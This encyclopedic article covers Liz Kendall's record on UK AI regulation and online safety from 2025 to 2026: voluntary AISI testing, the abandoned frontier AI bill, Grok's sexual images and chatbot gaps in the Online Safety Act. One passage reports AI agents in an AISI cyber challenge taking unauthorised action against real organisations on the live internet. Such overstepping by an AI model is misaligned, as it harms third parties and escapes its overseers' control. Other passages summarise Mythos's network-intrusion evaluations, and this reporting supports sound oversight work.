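# Liz Kendall on AI regulation and safety as UK technology secretary, 2025–2026

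## Who Liz Kendall is and what she was responsible for

Liz Kendall is a British Labour politician who served as Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology from 5 September 2025 to 20 July 2026. She was the cabinet minister in charge of the United Kingdom's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The country had no general AI law when she took the post or when she left it. Her government instead used voluntary safety tests of the most capable models, existing law on harmful online content, and public money for AI companies, data centres and training. Kendall now writes about AI as a backbench MP.

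### Career and appointment

Kendall has represented Leicester West since May 2010. According to her official biography, *The Rt Hon Liz Kendall MP*, she became work and pensions secretary on 5 July 2024, the day after Labour won the general election, and held that post until she moved to technology. Her task was to reshape the welfare system. *Who is new tech secretary Liz Kendall* (UKTN, 2025), a profile from the week of her move, mentions her part in the controversial tightening of eligibility for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* (Young, 2026) also credits her with the Youth Guarantee, a promise that every young person should be earning or learning.

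UKTN noted that Kendall, like her predecessor Peter Kyle, had a background more in politics than in the technology industry. She had a longer record on children and the internet. She ran a children's charity before entering Parliament, and in 2018 she sat on the House of Commons science committee while it studied the effects of social media on young people. She gathered evidence from schools in her constituency and submitted it to the inquiry.

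Kendall became technology secretary in a reshuffle by the prime minister, Keir Starmer. *Ministerial appointments* (2025), the official record, lists her as the replacement for Kyle, who moved to the Department for Business and Trade. Kanishka Narayan, who had been an MP for little more than a year, joined her as a junior minister two days later.

### The department and the bodies around it

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023 to promote research and innovation, see that new technologies were "safely developed and deployed", and modernise the government's digital services, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. Its senior civil servant, Emran Mian, described it to MPs as "a classic merger organisation". It combined parts of the former culture and business departments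 with staff from the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government.

According to the official page for her post, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, Kendall had overall responsibility for all of this. Junior ministers handled particular subjects. Narayan's brief, set out in *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, included the AI Security Institute and online safety. Kendall therefore answered to Parliament and the public for the two policies that matter most to AI safety, while Narayan supervised them day to day.

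The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for dangerous capabilities. The previous Conservative government launched it as the AI Safety Institute. In a February 2025 statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), ministers gave it a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", that is, whether or not the developer lets others download them. They were concerned about people misusing AI and about models causing harm without anyone directing them. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Letter AI Security Institute*, AISI works with the defence ministry's laboratory on scientific capabilities with both civil and military uses, and draws on the National Cyber Security Centre for cyber security expertise.

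AISI had no statutory footing, meaning that no Act of Parliament gave it legal duties or powers. It could not legally require a developer to hand over a model, so it tested models by agreement. AISI was part of DSIT, so ministers could set its direction. They could also ask Parliament to give it powers.

Ofcom, the independent communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that makes online services responsible for illegal content and for content harmful to children. Kendall could propose changes to the Act and press Ofcom to use its powers, but she could not take its enforcement decisions. The limits of her position were clear at a hearing on 3 December 2025, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025). Emily Darlington, a Labour member, complained that Ofcom would not demand information about social media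 companies' recommendation algorithms unless somebody first brought it evidence, which nobody could gather without seeing the algorithms. Kendall replied that Ofcom could already ask for this information where it believed an algorithm was driving illegal content or content harmful to children. When another member suggested that the committee test this by filing a complaint, she offered to submit one herself.

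By the following July she had asked Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, for an urgent review of whether the regulator had the right skills and priorities for the job. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the committee and once worked at Ofcom, thought ministers had more influence than the formal division of responsibilities implied. In her view, an independent regulator still responds heavily to the government's political will.

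Similarly, ministers set the total research budget and its broad priorities, while a public body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and the research councils under it chose what to fund. MPs questioned Kendall about this arrangement in July 2026, when one council was consulting on savings that physicists feared would lead to job losses. Darlington asked whether she would overrule a decision that put British physics at risk. Kendall declined to answer a hypothetical question, and Onwurah said the committee was "very confused as to who is accountable and responsible".

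Kendall shared some decisions with cabinet colleagues. She and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, jointly led talks on AI and copyright. Darren Jones in the Cabinet Office was responsible for digital identity policy, while DSIT built the underlying system. DSIT, the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice shared responsibility for tackling online abuse of women, with DSIT covering the platforms' conduct.

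### The promise of binding rules

In *Kickstart economic growth*, the economic chapter of its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", so that these models would be built and used safely. In the same sentence, it promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people.

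The pledge was deliberately narrow, covering a few developers but not the many businesses that merely use AI. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a law firm's commentary, contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act, which is far broader in scope. The best clue to the pledge's content was Kyle's statement in February 2024, while in opposition, that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share the results of their safety tests. At the time, any sharing of those results was voluntary.

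The wording softened once Labour was in power. The King's Speech, written by ministers and read by the monarch, sets out a government's plans for new laws. *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), delivered on 17 July, said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Most of the legislative plans in the published text have the name of a bill beside them in square brackets, but the sentence on AI does not. In *What did the UK King's Speech contain for business?*, Osborne Clarke, another law firm, counted only two references to AI in the speech's briefing notes. It inferred that the legislation was not ready or that ministers meant to consult again because they disagreed about the harder questions.

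Fourteen months later, ministers had still not introduced a bill. They had repeated the commitment, most recently at London Tech Week in June 2025, but had not even published a consultation, as City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported during the reshuffle. Andrea Miotti, chief executive of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told the paper that companies were rushing to build superintelligence and that "every delay puts us all at risk".

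City AM also cited recent YouGov polling in which nearly four in five Britons supported a UK regulator for AI, and about three-quarters wanted AISI to have statutory powers. Ninety per cent favoured official approval before a company trained a frontier model, which goes well beyond anything in the manifesto. The figures suggest that public opinion did not hold the bill back. They are weaker evidence that voters would have rewarded ministers for passing it, since people can support a measure without caring much about it.

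Kendall inherited a promise with a clear target but uncertain content and no timetable. She also inherited a testing institute that depended on the voluntary cooperation of the companies whose models it tested.

### What she put first

Kendall set out her priorities at the December hearing, her first before the committee as technology secretary. She said economic growth was her "overwhelming focus" and that she saw no route to much better growth without science and technology. Her next priority was public services, and she wanted digital technology and AI to help reorganise them around the people who use them. She said Starmer had chosen her partly for her background in public service reform.

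Her remaining priority was to keep children safe online and to give workers the skills they would need as AI changed their jobs. She regarded both as conditions for everything else. She told the committee that many people were worried about AI and that the government had a duty to show them they could share in its benefits. One of her measures of success was a target of training 7.5 million workers in AI and technology.

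This list includes the safety of children using online services but not dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The committee shared this omission, since none of its 83 questions that morning concerned AISI. Near the end, Onwurah asked whether an AI bill was coming, and Kendall said she was thinking of action in specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing Bill".

When Onwurah asked how Kendall's vision differed from Kyle's, Kendall replied, "They are completely in alignment." The one difference she named was that she was a woman and a feminist and wanted more women in science and technology, for which she had already set up a taskforce.

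That day George Freeman, a Conservative former science minister, criticised DSIT for starting to look like a department for AI and advanced technology rather than research. Times Higher Education's *DSIT's AI and technology obsession overplayed* (2025) linked his remark to an older worry that Kyle had concentrated on AI and online safety and left research policy to the science minister, Patrick Vallance. Kendall rejected the criticism and pointed to the government's plans for life sciences, engineering biology and quantum technology. Freeman raised it again seven months later and got much the same answer.

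That second hearing took place on 8 July 2026, twelve days before she left office, and is transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Onwurah asked Kendall to name her most significant achievements. Kendall began with support for British AI companies, through a £500 million investment fund called Sovereign AI and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. She called AI the engine "not just of economic power but of hard power", and argued that Britain needed more control over it. She then named the ban on social media companies serving under-16s, which she had announced the month before, and her work for women in science and technology, including a new charter on maternity pay and leave for researchers.

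She did not list AI safety testing among the things that made her proudest. This doesn't mean that nothing happened at AISI during her tenure. The institute predated her, Narayan held the brief, and ministers asked what makes them proudest tend to choose things they started. But the question was open, and she could have named AISI, the part of her department that dealt most directly with the risks Labour's manifesto had promised to regulate.

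### Departure and the end of DSIT

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on Monday 20 July 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *Burnham announces slate of new ministers*), and Kendall left the government the same day. The official list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), includes her among more than thirty departing ministers, along with Kyle and Vallance.

In a statement that day she called serving in a Labour government "the privilege of my life" and offered Burnham her support. She returned to two of the achievements she had named to MPs. She said Britain could either shape AI to its own advantage or be "left at its mercy and whim", and that she expected the under-16 ban to be one of the government's lasting achievements. She also wished her successor well, though Young pointed out that nobody knew who that would be or whether the job would survive. Burnham was already considering breaking up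 DSIT, despite objections from technology industry leaders.

Burnham abolished the post of technology secretary, and a government fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, explained where DSIT's work would go. AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport under Nandy. Science and innovation went to the business ministry, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade under Jonathan Reynolds.

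The government argued that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong in the departments where they can have the most effect. The Institute for Government, a think tank, disagreed. It judged DSIT a rare example of a new department with a clear logic, because it had brought related policies together, and saw most of Burnham's changes as a return to the arrangements before 2023. Two weeks after the announcement, Onwurah's committee wrote to three secretaries of state because it still could not tell where DSIT's civil servants would work or which ministers would hold which briefs, according to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.

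Burnham promoted Narayan on 20 July to Minister for Artificial Intelligence, based jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, with the right to attend Cabinet. That is a step below full membership, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, reported that no AI minister had attended Cabinet before. Narayan called it a sign of Burnham's "deep commitment to AI's importance". The head of the British cloud company Civo said in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* that keeping and promoting Narayan would reassure businesses.

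Four days later the government announced an AI Taskforce, led by Narayan, chaired by Vallance and modelled partly on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce. The announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, gives the taskforce's purpose as transforming public services and spreading growth, and mentions AISI only to say that it will move to the same central office. Narayan's current portfolio, listed on his official page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, covers AISI, AI strategy, Sovereign AI and the data centre programme, but no longer includes online safety. Under Kendall, one junior minister handled both online safety and the testing of frontier models, and she answered for both as secretary of state. Since July 2026 the two have belonged to different departments.

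## Frontier AI: voluntary testing and no general law

While Kendall was technology secretary, the government's main safeguard against dangerous frontier models was voluntary testing by AISI. Labour's promised law on frontier AI developers never reached Parliament. Kendall defended this voluntary approach in office. Since leaving, she has called for developers to be more open and to allow outside checks, but not for a British law requiring them to do so.

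### How AISI tested a model

A test began when a developer gave AISI access to a model, before or after its release. AISI's researchers measured what the model could do in areas such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and how well its safeguards worked. They reported their findings to the developer, largely in private, and the developer decided what to change.

Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, described the arrangement to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 3 March 2026 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). He said much of the conversation had to stay private because it involved classified or commercially sensitive material. He called the cooperation "very successful so far" and said companies had strengthened their models' guardrails in response to AISI's feedback.

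Baroness Lloyd, a junior technology minister, told the Lords on 4 June that AISI had tested over 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that had changed their safeguards because of its findings (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She said AISI also shared what it learned with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. Because the arrangement was private, the public had to take ministers' word that companies had made changes, and could not tell which of AISI's recommendations they had turned down.

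The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, to find out what they could do if misused. This testing carries its own risk. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, eight days after Kendall left office. AISI had run one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later.

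### The Mythos test

The best-known model test during Kendall's tenure was of Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected partners. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that Anthropic also gave AISI early access. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords that no other government body outside the United States had received the model for safety testing.

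The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" challenges, a model must break into a target system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded on them 73% of the time.

These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

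Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure revealed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their network. AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended systems, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results may also have understated the model's ability, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and performance was still improving at that limit.

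The results soon went out of date. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI had estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut this to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

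In a speech on 28 April, Kendall said AISI had "tested and verified" Anthropic's claim that Mythos could discover new vulnerabilities. The published results were somewhat narrower because they came from simulated targets. AISI planned to track the discovery of flaws in real systems later.

The test gave ministers evidence that did not come from the company selling the model, and AISI used it to urge organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems. But Anthropic, not AISI, decided who could use Mythos. In June, peers drew opposite lessons from this. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, thought Anthropic's decision to submit the model for testing showed that companies had a commercial incentive to put safety first. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, from Labour, warned that a company more interested in profit might not hold such a model back from the public. The episode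 is good evidence that voluntary testing can work when a developer wants it, but does not show what would happen if a developer refused.

### The promised bill and the question of a dangerous model

By December 2025 ministers no longer spoke of the bill Labour had promised in 2024 as certain. A week after Kendall told MPs she was not considering an all-encompassing bill, Narayan argued in the Commons debate *AI Safety* (2025) that the "vast majority" of AI should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning where somebody applies it to a particular task. If an employer uses AI to choose whom to hire, for instance, equality law already applies. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, interrupted to say that she knew of no British cases on that kind of algorithmic bias.

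Narayan would not predict when a bill might come and promised only to keep Parliament informed about the timing of "any consultation". Eight days later, in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) said that AI was "already regulated in the UK" and that the government would act where existing laws were not enough.

The clearest account of the policy came at the Lords committee on 3 March, just after Kendall had praised AISI. She credited Rishi Sunak with setting it up and compared it to NICE, which assesses medicines for the National Health Service, because both were British inventions that other countries could learn from. She added that the people most ambitious for AI were often the most responsible, since they knew it would succeed only if the public trusted the guardrails.

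Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a Labour peer, then asked whether the government still intended to give AISI a statutory footing and, if not, what AISI could do to stop the spread of a "really dangerous" problem.

Mian answered first, describing AISI's cooperation with developers and its public report on trends in frontier AI. He said the government would keep using its existing regulatory frameworks and strengthen them where necessary, and mentioned the cyber security bill then before Parliament and planned changes to online safety law. Kendall then gave an example of these changes, a plan to close a gap in the law on chatbots. Jones asked whether the government therefore planned to proceed case by case rather than create an overall statutory responsibility. "Yes," Kendall replied, "we are definitely looking at individual cases".

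Neither of them named a power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Lord Duncan of Springbank asked whether Kendall would ban companies that ignored British values. She cited Ofcom's powers to fine a service up to 10% of its relevant worldwide revenue or have it blocked in the UK. Parliament created those powers to enforce the Online Safety Act, not to deal with a model that is dangerous because it is good at breaking into computer networks.

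Kendall's short answer is understandable, since the session was nearly over and she had another appointment. But Lloyd did not name such a power in the Lords debate in June either, even though ministers had more time to prepare for it.

### The 2026 King's Speech and the Lords debate

By June the bill was also no longer in the government's programme. The 2024 King's Speech had mentioned legislation for the most powerful models, but *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), delivered on 13 May, does not mention AI. It includes a cyber security bill and a Regulating for Growth Bill, whose stated purpose is to reduce unnecessary regulation.

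The wider plans for the second bill would create "sandboxes", controlled settings in which businesses can test new products, including AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *UK* (2026). These plans would not place duties on frontier developers. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*, reported that industry groups welcomed the sandboxes but wanted clarity about the rules, while others worried about weaker safeguards and less scrutiny by Parliament.

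In the debate on 4 June, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, described the bill as "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Lloyd spoke for the government without explaining what had changed, so Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, asked her directly. She replied that AI was a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understood the risks in their sectors. In January the government had asked 19 of them to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI.

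This is a reasonable argument against a single regulator for every use of AI, which Harper did not want either. A medicines regulator probably does know more about AI in drug trials than a new AI regulator would. The argument is much weaker against the law Labour had promised, which was to cover a handful of developers. A model that can take over a corporate network is dangerous before any hospital or bank uses it, and the danger is not confined to one sector. Ministers' own wording allowed for this exception. Narayan had said the "vast majority" of AI should be regulated at the point of use, and Lloyd said "most". Neither explained how the government would regulate the rest.

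Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, asked Lloyd whether ministers would consider rules at the point of development, whether they would require testing of high-risk models before release, and when they would consult. Lloyd gave no date for a consultation.

Tarassenko's proposal was more limited. He had drafted a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body, because a future government could otherwise close it or change its purpose overnight. He wanted it to advise on whether systems designed by other AI systems were safe to use or should be banned, with ministers acting on the advice. This kind of statutory footing could protect AISI from ministers without giving it power over developers, and the government would still decide on any ban.

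### Kendall's case and the "double betrayal"

Kendall made her fullest argument in office in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), a speech at the defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) on 28 April 2026. Three parts of the speech concern the safety of frontier models. She said AISI's expertise put Britain in a strong position to deal with powerful models, and pointed to the Mythos test. She listed a "pragmatic not dogmatic approach to regulation" among the strengths that would help British AI companies grow. She also wanted Britain to set standards with its allies, starting with best practice on evaluating models, which the international network of AI security institutes, chaired by Britain, was due to publish in July.

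These reasons are consistent, but they support testing more directly than they support having no law. AISI's expertise would be just as useful if developers had a duty to submit their models for testing. Alexander argued that regulation need not harm growth, and other peers agreed. Shared evaluation standards also do not oblige developers to have their models evaluated.

Near the end of the speech, Kendall addressed those who wanted to "Pause AI", including some in Parliament, without naming anyone. She said a pause would be "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. She argued that it would signal that the country was closed to new ideas, while other nations would exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. She presented the real choice as one between shaping AI and being left at its mercy.

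The second half of this argument is strong against a pause by Britain alone, because the most powerful models came from American companies, and stopping work in London would not have stopped them. The argument is much weaker against an international pause, because countries that kept to it would not be racing ahead. Kendall could have answered that other countries would not keep to it, but her RUSI speech did not discuss an international pause. Lord Markham, a Conservative, made a similar argument about regulation in June, saying it would tie Britain's hands unless every country and terrorist group accepted the same rules.

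Her argument also did not address the position of most of her critics in Parliament. Nobody in the June debate asked for a general pause. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative who thought the government was doing dangerously little, called banning the technology "a really bad idea". She wanted a commission like the one that examined human embryology in the 1980s. Watson, who supports ControlAI's campaign on superintelligence, wanted binding rules for the most powerful models, as Labour had in 2024. Because Kendall presented the choice as one between progress and retreat, she did not have to explain why such a law would also be a betrayal.

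Young made a better case against such a law than Kendall did. He argued that compliance costs would favour large companies with legal departments over small challengers, and that Britain could lose its place as third in the world in AI if rules were strict. He preferred a framework agreed with the United States and built into trade deals. At the March hearing, Duncan had suggested that American companies might leave, and pointed out that there was no British equivalent to replace them. Kendall replied that she did not believe in a "blanket approach" and would insist on the law where there were specific harms.

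How likely companies are to leave is uncertain. Neither Young nor Markham named a frontier developer that had left a country because of safety rules. Lord Black of Brentwood, a Conservative, gave an example of a large American company complying with a British rule rather than leaving. Google had just announced that publishers worldwide would get more control over its use of their work, after the British competition regulator imposed binding requirements on its search business. Black is a newspaper executive and has an interest in the matter, and a search engine with an established market is in a different position from a company deciding where to launch a new model.

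Kendall used the speed of AI progress as a reason to invest quickly, while Watson and Tarassenko saw it as a reason to legislate quickly. At RUSI she said that models' capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. These figures were close to AISI's estimates for cyber tasks, though she applied them to AI in general. In *24 Months*, an essay she wrote while in office, she noted that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown four to five times a year for over a decade, and warned that countries do not gain by waiting in such periods.

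### Human control after July 2026

The new government kept the voluntary system but changed its tone. In October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. He compared the present with the 1830s, when laws protecting children in factories achieved little until the government appointed inspectors to enforce them. The comparison supports the case for a well-staffed AISI, which by then had over a hundred technical experts, but unlike the factory inspectors, AISI has no laws to enforce.

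Kendall returned to the subject on 30 November in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), urging the government to commit to the principle that humans will ultimately control AI. She was responding to predictions of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and so become better at making further improvements. She did not want to stop AI from helping to develop AI, which she considered central to its value, but argued that humans "must not be taken out of the loop altogether". Her principle would require more transparency about models, especially the most powerful ones, independent checks of companies' safety claims, openness from companies about serious incidents, and remedies where safety was compromised.

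This goes well beyond her RUSI speech, which set no conditions for frontier developers and did not mention recursive self-improvement. Independent verification and incident reporting would address two weaknesses of the system she had run, in which companies could decline a test and most findings stayed private. But she did not say whether these should be legal duties or who would enforce them, and she did not revive the 2024 promise or ask for AISI to be put on a statutory footing. As before, she expressed confidence in AISI, stressed the role of allies, warned about being left at AI's mercy and praised Britain's "pragmatic" regulation.

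She was also more explicit about why she doubted national law. She wrote that Britain cannot deal with the most serious risks through its own legislation because the most powerful models are in the United States and China. If AI does turn out to kill people, she wrote, "it can just as easily do it from abroad".

That is true of the worst cases, because a British ban would not protect Britain from a model running in another country. But Parliament could still require companies that sell models in Britain to share safety tests or report incidents, and the information would be valuable wherever the models were built. Kendall had relied on similar leverage in March, when she said an American-owned service must obey British law or face fines and blocking. Her essay rejects relying on national law alone, which few of her critics had proposed. Clement-Jones and Watson wanted Britain to act, but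 neither claimed that British action alone would be enough.

Burnham made his own statement that afternoon to the Commons Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be used for good purposes and kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on these lines when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

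The first three are close to Kendall's demands. She and Burnham differed more on urgency. Kendall welcomed his plans for the G20 but argued that Britain could not wait until the following November for significant progress, and complained that AI had not been a top priority for the government. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. Neither said how much human involvement would count as control, which is the hard part of the principle because both accept that AI can be useful and companies already use it to build their next models.

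Burnham also had AISI publish a letter warning him about the risks. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), the institute's director and research director, wrote that they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This is a serious difficulty for the case-by-case approach that Kendall described in March and for Narayan's promise to legislate where necessary, because both depend on ministers seeing a problem early enough to pass a law about it.

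Burnham did promise the cyber security bill that day. It covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. He asked frontier developers to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they remain free to decline.

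## Online safety: Grok, chatbots and children

Companies that run online services, unlike frontier AI developers, already had legal duties under the Online Safety Act when Kendall took office. But Parliament wrote the Act before AI chatbots were common, and Kendall spent much of her time as technology secretary on AI products that did not fit it well.

### Sexual images on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of Musk's social network X can ask Grok's account there for pictures, which other users can then see. Musk announced an image-editing feature in December 2025, and people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026) contains a letter to Kendall with 48 signatures, which cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated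 three million photorealistic sexualised images.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026. That week X limited image creation to paying subscribers. In the UK government's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool*, Kendall called it "totally unacceptable" that Grok would still make such images for anyone willing to pay. She said she expected Ofcom to use its full legal powers.

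On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. In *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, Kendall (2026) told MPs that the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse images, had reported criminal imagery of children as young as 11. She urged X to act without waiting for the investigation's result. She also wanted a timetable from Ofcom and said the investigation "must not take months and months". Some MPs wanted the government to leave X, but she said the government would stay for the time being because X had 19 million users in Britain and more than a quarter of them relied on it as their main source of news.

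Ofcom had to establish whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal images, taken proportionate steps to keep users from seeing them, and removed them quickly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains the procedure. Ofcom gathers evidence, and if it has reasonable grounds to believe a company broke the law, it issues a provisional notice. The company can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom can then fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site in Britain, or advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from it.

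X changed Grok long before Ofcom reached that stage. Ofcom (2026) reported on 15 January that X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account creating intimate images of people. In March Kendall told peers that Grok "did change" and that the government would keep monitoring it. But The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

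On 14 October, nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content. Ofcom had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes access pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties to protect children without deciding whether X had breached them. Ofcom was still gathering evidence about illegal content and hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

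### Free speech and delay

Musk said in response to the investigation that the UK wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). Sky News' *Ofcom investigating X* (2026) quotes a speaker at a London news conference who disliked the Grok feature but feared that Britain would suppress Grok and free speech with it. He preferred to talk to the company, which he said had already made one or two concessions. Kendall answered in the Commons that such images "are not freedom of speech" but abuse, according to Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Kendall*.

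Kendall was right about the images, since sharing them without consent was already a crime. But her answer did not address the objection that blocking X would have cut millions of people off from lawful speech. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that the law set a high bar for blocking a site and that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely, because of the effect on freedom of expression. Kendall mentioned blocking in both January and March, but a fine was always more likely.

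In the same update, Ofcom said that such investigations typically take months because it must run a fair process if its decisions are to "stick". That is a good reason not to rush, and X's early change brought some improvement for victims before a verdict. But the need for a fair process is a less convincing explanation for nine months without a provisional notice in a case that Ofcom itself called urgent.

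Ministers had also been slow to act. In 2025 Parliament had made it an offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, but ministers had not yet brought the offence into force. Westminster Brief's *Social Media* records a Liberal Democrat peer asking why they had waited for months until the Grok scandal. *Grok Was Not an Accident*, a commentary by the online safety charity SWGfL, argued that peers had repeatedly warned of this harm. Kendall told MPs on 12 January that the offence would be in force that week, but Ofcom gave the date as 6 February.

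### The new offences

The creation offence applies to the person who makes an image or asks for it. Kendall also said she would make it a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, which means platforms must act to prevent it without waiting for complaints. She announced a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude images, to reach the companies that supply the tools.

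Parliament passed the ban in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a nudification tool, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government commits to introducing social media restrictions for children* (2026). It also lets courts order the deletion of intimate images. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a report and stop people uploading it again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Kendall wanted women to have to report an image only once. The UK government's fact sheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a separate offence for AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse images. Such models had been legal in Britain.

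The nudification ban might not have covered Grok. Kendall said it would apply to tools "designed to create non-consensual intimate images", whereas Grok is a general chatbot that people misused. According to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Act also makes it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that generates certain prohibited content, an offence that seems closer to the Grok case.

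*Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a commentary by another law firm, Kingsley Napley, gave 29 June 2026 as the date the Act would take effect. Parts of an Act can start at different times, so its offences and duties may not all have applied from that date. Some protections came later, as Ofcom (2026) warned companies on 9 September that their deadline for curbing the spread of such images, including deepfakes, was only weeks away.

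### Three chatbots and the gap in the Act

Before the Grok scandal, Kendall had already identified a wider gap in the law. She told a UK Parliament committee on 3 December 2025 that, at her request, officials had checked whether the Online Safety Act covered all AI chatbots and concluded that it did not. She promised to legislate if necessary, and to ask Ofcom to set out what it expected of the chatbots that the Act did cover. She also planned an event on AI and children with the NSPCC, a children's charity, and a campaign encouraging parents in Yorkshire and the Midlands to talk to their children about online risks. She brought up chatbots again when an MP asked about banning smartphones for children.

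She explained the gap to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in March 2026. Suppose that three chatbots give a child the same harmful answer:

- A chatbot that searches the live web to write its answer counts as a search service, so the Act applied.
- A chatbot whose answers users can share with one another is a user-to-user service, meaning one where users can meet content that others have posted or shared. The Act applied to this too.
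- A chatbot that only talks privately with its user, without searching the web, is neither. The Act generally did not apply, even though the child would read the same words.

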